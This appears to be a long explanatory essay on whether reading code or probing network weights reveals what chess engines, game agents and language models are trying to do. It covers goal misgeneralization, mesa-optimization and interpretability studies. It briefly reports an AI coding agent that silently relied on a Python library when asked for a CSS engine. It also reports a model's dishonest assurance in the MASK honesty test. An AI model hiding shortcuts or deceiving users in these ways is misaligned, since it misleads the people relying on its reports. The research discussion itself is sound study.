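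Much of the network has the same format as the scoring tables in *Sunfish*. A participant in another forum discussion, *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?*, explains that a popular form of NNUE has 256 sets of such tables for each square the king can stand on. With ten kinds of piece and 64 squares, that makes 256 × 10 × 64 × 64, or about 10.5 million numbers, and nobody gave any of the 256 sets a purpose.

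A few hand-written lines remain around the network. In a 2025 copy of Stockfish's evaluation code, one line reduces the score as the game approaches a draw under the fifty-move rule, which applies after 100 half-moves without a capture or a pawn move. The line multiplies the score by the number of such half-moves, divides by 212, and subtracts the result from the score. After 53 half-moves, a score of 400 falls to 300. Another line keeps the network's scores below those for proven wins, so a reader can still see that the program ranks a forced checkmate above any position scored only by the network.

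The displayed scores have also changed meaning. According to Stockfish's FAQ, +1.0 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, whatever the material. Stockfish converts its scores to this scale only to display them, and its search compares the unconverted numbers. The new scale therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that such programs are trying to win.

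Stockfish also can't comment on the move it made. "That is not possible," according to its documentation, and users who want comments have to write their own logic. A classical engine can't write comments either, but it can break its score down into separate terms, as an engineer could have done for Deep Blue's queen move. A note in the 2025 code still describes a function that gives the "values of each evaluation term", though the function now prints the network's output and a final total.

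Stockfish's search is still hand-written, but it is much more selective than plain minimax. According to the FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50, which still amounts to 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, positions. The program discards more than 90 per cent of the moves, so it sometimes misses short checkmates that minimax would find.

In AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design, a network also influences which moves the search examines. It gives each position an expected result and each legal move a probability, P, of being the one to play. The search then runs many trials. At each step of a trial, it takes the move with the highest value of

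average result so far + P × √N / (1 + n)

where N is the number of trials that have reached the position and n is the number that tried this move. (The full formula also multiplies the second term by a constant.)

Suppose N is 100. One move has an average result of 0.55 after 49 trials and a P of 0.50, so it scores 0.55 + 0.50 × 10/50 = 0.65. A sacrifice has an average of 0.50 after one trial and a P of 0.02, so it scores 0.50 + 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.60, and the search passes it over. If P had been 0.10, the sacrifice would have scored 1.00 and the search would have tried it next. A reader can check this arithmetic but can't find the reason P was 0.02 in any line of the code.

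AlphaZero's code still defines a win, but it scores every win as 1, however long it takes. The code has no equivalent of the subtraction that makes classical engines prefer quick mates, so any such preference would be in the weights.

A network can also play chess without any outside search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one with 270 million weights. They trained it on Stockfish's assessments of positions from ten million games, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The code around it uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, then plays the move with the highest estimate. When several moves looked certain to win, the program sometimes switched between plans and failed to finish the game, so the team let Stockfish choose in such positions.

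A search leaves a record of the future positions that a program compared. If a chess program gives up a rook and mates five moves later, the record can show that it gave up the rook to get the mate. A network that plays without a search leaves no such record, though it may still look ahead internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban does this. Nobody can see this kind of planning by reading the code around the network.

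The code that runs a language model contains nothing about chess, legal moves or winning, though the model will play a game if a user asks for one. The network gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a short loop picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Yudkowsky and Soares make the general point in *Grown, Not Crafted*, from the supplement to their book, that AIs are code running on computers but are unlike handcrafted software.

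### Why the training code doesn't state the goal

Someone might hope to find the goal in the code that trained the network, which is often short and easy to read. For a network that learns from finished games, the main part could look like this:

```
for position, result in games:
    guess = network(weights, position)
    error = (guess - result) ** 2
    weights = weights - 0.01 * slope(error, weights)
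```

The third line measures how far the network's guess was from the result. If the network gives a position 0.65 and the player goes on to win, the error is (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12. The last line changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Anyone who can read the code should therefore agree that the training objective is to make the error small.

But these lines are instructions for changing weights, and the finished program doesn't run them. When it plays, it has no result to compare with its guess. Many sets of weights would also give small errors on the same games but different guesses for positions that never occurred in them, and you can't tell from the code which set training will produce.

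*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its designers or training shaped it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal. To count as an optimizer, a system must search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. *Sunfish* meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't. For most neural networks, nobody can tell from the training code whether they meet it.

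"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training objective the "base objective". If the trained network is itself an optimizer, the standard it uses to choose is its "mesa-objective", which no programmer specified. The "behavioral objective" is the one a perfect observer would infer from what the system does. The paper accepts that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That description is as uninformative as the greedy reading of the windscreen wiper.

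In one example, training rewards a program for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. A program that goes to doors and one that goes to red things will get the same reward. If the doors later turn blue and the maze contains other red objects, the two programs will go to different places, even though the same training code could have produced either.

Stockfish shows how a program's training objective can differ from the goal people attribute to it. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored. The training objective was largely to agree with Leela, but few people would say that Stockfish is trying to do that when it plays.

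### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiments on this difference use CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player has to get past obstacles, and only the coin brings a reward. When researchers moved the coin, a trained program still went to the end of the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first reported this behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they put the coin in random places after training, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but seemed to pursue the wrong goal.

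Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The reward was the same in both cases, so someone who read only the reward code could not have predicted the difference.

The first agent's goal is harder to identify. It might have been to run right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall.

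The training method also produced a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the "actor" that chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached it, but the actor kept going. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

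This matters for newer attempts to find out what agents value. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies an agent trained for 10 billion steps in the survival game Crafter. It reports how the critic's estimate changed when one thing at a time was altered in what the agent observed. For example, the value of a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. This is good evidence about what the critic has learned, but as the permeable wall showed, the actor may be heading for something else.

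Langosco and colleagues also applied the comparison between agents and devices to paths through a simple grid. A path that led competently to the wrong place was about 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. But they say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent could run past coins because it follows rules of thumb, without representing any goal.

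Later work has mostly confirmed the result and found ways to prevent it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the training coins over the last 20 per cent of the level was enough to produce an agent that went for coins wherever they were.

The number of coins an agent collects may not show whether it is pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of new levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to better avoidance of monsters and lava. The paper also reports that another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without further reward, did learn to pursue the coin.

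*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing the training objective. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of a hundred. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1 per cent of its average reward, so training for a high average does little to change this behaviour. Training for minimax regret is meant to reduce the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best possible result, and in the unusual level that shortfall may be the entire reward. The researchers prove that goal misgeneralization is possible when training for average reward, even if the result is close to the best average, but not when training for minimax regret. In practice, their regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always find the ideal policy.

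Even the code for an agent's latest training may not be enough to predict its goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. Most agents trained in two stages, with different objects in each. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects and rated every object using the method used to rate chess players. For about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the ratings correctly predicted which object an agent would usually choose. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never had to choose between in training.

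Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second stage no longer rewarded, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. Language models also go through several training stages. Brown and Young list learning from text, imitation of examples, reward based on human feedback, and reward for answers that a program can check. Each stage has its own objective, so it is unclear which one a reader should take as the model's goal.

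In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced an extreme case in a small language model. They first trained it to answer as either of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses questions labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model's accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on these questions but fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B, because it now almost always answered as Alice. Rewarding correct answers to questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

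In both cases, the reward was for correct answers, and no part of it encouraged refusal. The experiment shows that a model can get better at a task that training rewards and stop doing it elsewhere. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the two characters.

### Readable code that no person wrote

A learned system can also produce ordinary source code. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), found a simple rule for assigning work to Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google DeepMind lists interpretability, predictability and ease of debugging among the advantages of the rule's human-readable code.

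AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, and fixed code runs and scores each new version (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used it to improve methods for learning to play games, scoring each version by how little a perfect opponent could exploit the resulting strategy. The system favoured high-scoring programs as starting points for further changes, and the instruction to the language model was "Modify the following code to improve fitness (reduce exploitability)."

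People's intentions enter this process through the problem statement, the starting program and the scoring code, but those intentions may be unclear even there. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Suppose the final program multiplies something by 0.37. A reader can see what this number does and test what happens without it, but the only reason it is 0.37 may be that versions with this number scored well. The same is true of many numbers in hand-written engines, such as the 212 in Stockfish, since its developers require every change to the search to pass tests in actual games. However, a person usually had some reason for trying the change. The trial judge in Singapore could ask what B2C2's programmer had in mind, but there may be no person who had a reason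 for a detail that AlphaEvolve produced.

AI systems now write chess programs too. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess engines that AI coding agents wrote in many languages, including some that hardly anyone uses. Of the 29 engines in the main collection, 27 passed an audit for signs of copying. They shared the standard structure of a chess program but differed considerably in detail. Their evaluation functions are as open to inspection as Ethereal's, but a comment such as "penalty for isolated pawns" is no longer evidence of what a person thought the number was for.

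One agent was asked to write a chess engine in CSS, a language for describing how web pages look. Its engine silently used python-chess, a chess library written in Python. Someone reading the engine's code could find the library. Whether the agent was trying to deceive anyone is a question about the agent, whose own program consists mostly of weights.

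## What have researchers found inside networks that play games?

A network that plays chess without a search leaves no record of future positions that it compared. But anyone with the weights can run the network and record every number it calculates to choose a move. These numbers are unlabelled, so researchers have had to find out what some of them represent and whether the moves depend on them. Some of their most detailed results come from a chess network and a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

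### Probes and patching

A network's activations are the numbers it calculates while it runs. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information in them. Suppose a probe multiplies one activation by 2 and another by 1, then adds the results. If the activations are 0.9 and −0.2, the total is 1.6, and a positive total might mean that the player's move after next will be with a rook. Training adjusts the multipliers to make the probe right as often as possible on positions where the researchers already know the answer.

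An accurate probe shows that the information can be extracted from the activations. But a powerful probe might compute much of the answer itself, so researchers often train a second probe on a network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy. The network also might not use the information. For example, a probe might learn to count the pawns from a chess network's activations even if that count never affected a move.

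Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. A researcher runs the network on one position and then on a slightly different one, recording the activations. The researcher then runs it on the first position again, but replaces a few activations with those from the second. If the network becomes much less likely to choose its original move, that move depended on something in the replaced activations. Ablation is a cruder version in which the researcher sets some activations to zero.

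Researchers often measure the effect of patching in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. A move with a probability of 50 per cent has log odds of zero. If patching reduces its log odds by 1.5, its probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.5), or about 18 per cent.

### A rook move that has not happened yet

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied both methods to Leela Chess Zero. They removed its search and studied only the network that suggests moves, which has a Lichess rating above 2600 even without search. The network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and revises these lists in 15 stages, called layers. It then scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that information about future moves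 would also be stored in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that the stronger Leela network got wrong and those that a smaller, weaker one could solve, because the latter might not require looking ahead. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

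For each puzzle, the team looked for a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that greatly affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, the square they had changed mattered most in the early layers, and g6, where the knight lands, mattered most in the late ones. Neither result is surprising, but in the middle layers, patching h4 also had a large effect, even though the rook would land there only after Black's reply.

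The same was true on average. Patching the landing square of the player's follow-up move in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team found the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. Patching it reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

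Jenner and colleagues also found a route that the information takes. The network has 360 attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands. In a given position, just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million such connection values controls that link. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 values to zero together had a much smaller effect.

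Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the follow-up is a rook move, the "rook heads" could help the network calculate what the rook will attack from its new square. The team blocked these heads from carrying information away from that square, and did the same for knights and bishops. In puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

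Their probe compares pairs of squares. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U × h_y) · (V × h_1)

where h_1 is the network's list of numbers for the first move's landing square, h_y is its list for square y, and U and V are tables of weights that the probe learns. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess about where the follow-up will land. After layer 12, the guess was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights.

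Patching can partly substitute for the missing record of a search. If the network becomes much less likely to give up the knight when researchers change the information on h4, the sacrifice probably depended on what the rook could do there.

The evidence covers a narrow range of positions. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which looking ahead should help, and their selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the puzzles they kept, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. The team also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares several lines.

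*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines of play and alternative ones. Probes found some information about the seventh half-move, the player's fourth move, but with low accuracy. The head that Jenner's team had identified also carried information back from the player's third move. It mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active when it did not. When the first three half-moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

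To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Patching the landing square of one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz admits that the experiments can't establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, its first move depends on information about later ones, but a pattern matcher might fail in positions unlike those it was trained on.

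### A plan that researchers can read and edit

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze until every box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure. It received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

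In a 2025 paper on emergent planning, Thomas Bush and colleagues had already used probes to find plans in a network of this type. They suggested that it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 "channels", each a grid with one number for every square of the level. One channel has high numbers on squares from which a box will later be pushed right, and others do the same for the other directions. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover the more distant future, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

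The team classified 59 of the channels as path channels. To test this, they erased what these channels carried over from one step to the next but let the network recalculate what it could from the current picture. The share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. Erasing more channels might do more damage whatever they contained, so the team also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

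They could also change the network's next move by editing the plan. Editing the channels for box movements produced the move they wanted 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using the earlier probes. For the player's own movements, the rates were 53.2 per cent with the channels and 20.7 per cent with the probes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan.

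The weights show how the network builds a plan. It repeatedly recalculates each square's number from the numbers on that square and its neighbours, using small grids of weights called kernels. Suppose one kernel gives each square 0.8 times the number on the square to its left. If a box's square has a 1 in the "push right" channel, the next square gets 0.8, the one after that 0.64, and so on, which extends the plan to the right. Other kernels extend plans backwards from the targets or around corners. At a wall the number becomes negative, and the same kernels spread the negative number back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets another path replace them. When the team forced the numbers at one wall to be positive, the plan went through the wall.

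If two paths for a box compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The team found path channels, extending kernels and this kind of competition in four more networks they had trained separately, although the competition was less clear in some of them.

This knowledge helped the team fix a failure on large boards. The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones the plan faded before it reached the target. With the invented weight of 0.8, a plan ten squares long would fade to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises it to 0.96, and the plan would then end at 0.66. The team multiplied the real kernels by 1.2, and the network solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. (The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix describes 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The team also had to replace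 the part that chooses the next step with a small probe, because the original part works only on boards of the training size.

The case that this network is trying to get boxes onto targets is fairly strong. Its plans start from boxes and targets and avoid walls, and the network usually acts on those plans. It is less clear that the network is trying to use as few steps as possible, even though it lost 0.1 points for every step in training and usually takes short routes.

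Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes in its path channels, each missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one. They concluded that it chooses whichever plan connects first. A plan grows by about one square per calculation, so the shorter route is normally completed first, but nothing in the path channels represents a plan's length. The preference for short routes is therefore more like the habit of bringing the queen out early in Dennett's example than like the subtraction that makes a classical chess program choose the quicker mate.

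Taufeeque and colleagues say their network proves that agents with internal optimizers exist, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines them. They describe the network's search in unusual detail, but *Risks from Learned Optimization* also requires an explicit objective, which is harder to find. They compare the numbers in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how good each action is, but no part they describe scores a complete plan. They also can't explain what triggers the network's switch from one box to another. Whether the network meets the definition depends on whether an objective can be spread over the targets' locations and the kernels that connect plans to them.

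### Winning moves that disappear

In the Sokoban network, the plan usually determines the next move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which the plan does not determine the move that Leela's network makes. They tested the network at each layer by switching off everything the later layers would add and checking which move it chose. With every layer switched off, it played at a rating of 351. With only the last layer switched off, it reached 1670, and the complete network reached 2268.

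In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some layer but not in the network's final output. One of these puzzles has a forced mate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice. Another output, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The last column below shows its estimate when the network is run again on the position after the move.

| Move | Probability before the last layer | Final probability | Estimated chance of winning after the move |
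|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on b1 | 57.0% | 36.0% | 99.3% |
| Pawn to b5 | 8.9% | 36.1% | 0.2% |

The network on its own would push the pawn and lose. Overall, 87.3 per cent of the overridden solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

A middle layer might rank the right move highly for a bad reason. The queen capture already had a probability of 63 per cent after the first layer, when several other captures also ranked highly, so a rule of thumb such as "take something" could have ranked it first. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the tests from Jenner's team on these puzzles. Patching the landing square of the follow-up had an unusually large effect in 85.9 per cent of the puzzles they could test. Probes identified the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that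 the network solved.

They also cut the link that carries information back from the follow-up, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first before the last layer. This removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the other links in that head instead. Also cutting a second link that partly duplicates the first raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. These are minimum figures because the information may also travel by other routes. The results show that look-ahead still works in these puzzles and was necessary for many of the solutions, but the evidence that it produced nearly all of them is weaker.

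To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed terms such as king safety and threats from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8. For each layer, they calculated the average change in each term, weighted by the probability the layer gave each move. If a layer gives a 70 per cent probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to one that reduces it by 20, the average change is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

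The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to the activations just before the last layer, chosen to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the solution in 71.7 per cent of the overridden puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved. Adding random numbers of the same size helped much less.

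This is good evidence that a learned tendency towards caution causes many of the overrides. But with the same change, the network solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore answers that the last layer had overridden. It also makes bold moves more likely, and chess puzzles usually have bold solutions. In 98.3 per cent of the overridden puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their safety terms worked only by identifying such moves, and found that this explained only part of the effect.

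### To win, to play safely or to imitate?

One could say that when the network pushed the pawn, it was trying to win and made a mistake, that it was trying to play safely, or that it was trying to choose the move Leela's search would choose, since its training rewarded it for that.

The pawn move counts as a success only under the second answer. The steering experiment gives that answer some support, because weakening the network's caution changed its moves. But a network whose goal was safety would hardly give up pieces in thousands of puzzles, as this one does. The pawn move wasn't safe either, since the network's own estimate gave it a 99.4 per cent chance of losing afterwards. The caution also usually helps. Without the last layer, where many of the overrides happen, the network's rating is about 600 points lower and it misses 23.3 per cent of the difficult puzzles that it otherwise solves.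 So it seems more reasonable to treat the caution as a rule of thumb that serves some other goal. Someone could still insist that the caution is a preference in its own right, as one reader of *Sunfish* does about the scoring tables.

The first answer treats the override as a mistake like the horizon effect. The value head seems to support this, because in 97.0 per cent of the overridden puzzles it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice, though only once each move had been played on the board. In the original positions, it put the chance of winning at 21.6 per cent on average and the chance of losing at 36.3 per cent, so the network did not pass up a win that its value head had already detected.

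The network's moves don't depend on the value head. The two outputs share the same 15 layers, but neither is computed from the other. If every value estimate were reversed, the network alone would choose the same moves, whereas *Sunfish* with its scores reversed would play toward its own checkmate. The value head is therefore a poor place to look for the network's goal, as the critic was for the agent that ran past the coin.

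The third answer fits the training best. Jenner and colleagues note that this network learned from data that an earlier Leela network had produced while working with a search. Its move output learned to match how often the search had tried each move. If that search had also preferred quiet moves in positions like these, the overrides would have been successful imitation. Sandmann and colleagues checked by running the search with its original settings on every overridden puzzle. On average, the search spent 93.1 per cent of its trials on the winning move, so the network also failed at imitating the search. In 77.5 per cent of the puzzles, the network's preferences before the last layer were closer to the search's than its final preferences were.

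This result doesn't favour winning over imitation as the network's goal, because the search almost always chose the winning move, differing in only 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. The network missed the winning move in all 49, but that isn't evidence for imitation either, because the researchers had selected only puzzles in which the network missed it. As in the maze where every door was red, both goals lead to nearly the same choices. A better test would use positions in which the search misses the winning move but the network has enough information to find it.

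Look-ahead doesn't show which of the two goals a network has either. A commentator who wants to predict Kasparov's next move may have to work out the mate it leads to, without caring who wins. Calculating a follow-up is likewise useful both to a network that imitates a strong search and to one that is trying to win. The patching experiments show that the first move depends on the follow-up, which supports saying that the network gave up the knight because of the mate. They don't show whether the mate mattered as a way to win or as a clue to what the search would choose. The overridden puzzles also show that a network can calculate a plan and then not act on it, so finding a plan inside a network doesn't show that it is pursuing the plan's outcome.

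The network normally runs inside a larger program, whose hand-written search counts checkmate as a win. On the overridden puzzles, the program chose the winning move 53.7 per cent of the time when Sandmann and colleagues let it examine 8 positions, and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. Reversing the value head's estimates would change the program's moves, because the search compares those estimates. "It is trying to win" describes the whole program better than it describes the network, just as it describes *Sunfish* better than any routine that only decides which moves to examine first.

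## Can inspection show what a language model agent is trying to do?

A language model agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model, carries out the action the model chooses, describes the new situation, and repeats. The description usually includes a goal in plain English, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. No line of the surrounding code makes the model act on that goal, so we still have to find out what effect the words have, as with the variable called GOAL that no other line used.

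### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with published weights. The model had to cross a grid one step at a time, from a square marked A to a square marked G, and was instructed to take as few steps as possible. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 generated grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open space to dense mazes.

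The researchers let the model see the whole grid. In an earlier version that hid distant squares, the model had backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, and they found it hard to tell whether it lacked ability or purpose.

On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. In open grids it made no mistakes, but in the densest mazes only 66.6 per cent of its moves were right. The team also reflected and rotated the grids, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped A with G. None of these changes made a significant difference, which suggests that the model was heading for G wherever G was, rather than following a habit such as moving up and to the right.

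In some grids, the team added a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached G in every run. The team then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still nearly always reached G, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and only one passed a key. The model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached G 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

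Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. A more ordinary explanation is that the model took a warning in those instructions too seriously and fetched the key because it expected to need it. Even for grids with no door, the instructions explained how keys and doors work and warned that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. If this explanation is right, the model had a false belief about the grid but no second goal. Running the same grids without the warning would help to decide between the two explanations.

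### Its map and its plans

The team also recorded the model's activations just before it began to reason in words and just before it answered. They trained a probe to identify what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. The probe's predictions for all the squares make up a map of the grid.

The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. Its maps usually marked the true positions of A and G, but often marked neighbouring squares too, and they were poor on walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for A or G was less than two squares out on average. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares correctly on grids where the main probe reached 75.7 per cent, so the main probe may have computed some of the map itself rather than extracting it from the model.

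Unlike behavioural tests, these maps let researchers check whether a wrong move fits the model's own picture of the grid. Suppose G is directly above the agent and the model moves right, which is a mistake in the real grid. If the model's map puts G further to the right, the move makes sense, and the fault is in the map. Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves were among them. They conclude that many of its failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to purely behavioural measures.

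The figure needs some caution because, in open space, two of the four directions often lead closer to G, so some wrong moves will match the map by luck. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did (82.5 per cent against about 87 per cent). Moves that were wrong on the map were usually right in the real grid (86.6 per cent of them on the smallest grids and 61.1 per cent on the largest), so the model evidently had information that the probe missed. When the team allowed for imprecision in the maps by accepting several possible positions for A and G, the maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but accepting more positions also makes more moves count as right.

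A different probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, while the accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid to its next step. Longer plans were easier to predict before reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, but paths often continue in the same direction, so a probe that could predict only the first move could beat random guessing by repeating it.

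To test whether the model uses such information, the team moved A or G and patched activations from the altered grid into a run on the original. They used only pairs of grids that required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it only at the grid squares or immediately before the answer. Those patches come close to replacing the input grid or the answer, so their effect reveals little about the map.

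Much narrower edits affected the moves of the chess and Sokoban networks, but nobody has shown that GPT-OSS-20B chooses its moves using the map that the probes decode. Even if it does, the map wouldn't show that G is the model's goal, because a model instructed to avoid G would also need to represent its location. The researchers supplied the label "goal" when they trained the probe. The model's repeated moves to G are still the best evidence that it was trying to reach that square.

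### Two unknowns at once

The useless key is an example of a general difficulty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two, we can often work out the third. We can usually take an animal's desires for granted, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog walks past a covered bowl of meat, it probably doesn't know the meat is there. With a language model, we know only the actions and have to guess both the beliefs and the desires.

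Chess programs are easier to interpret in this respect. The two readers of *Sunfish* disagree about whether its tables hold beliefs or preferences, but they agree about which part of its memory holds the board position, and neither has to consider whether the program is imitating a weak player.

With a language model this is a real possibility. Smith and colleagues discuss a scenario from an honesty test called MASK, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, which the test would count as dishonest. But it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might.

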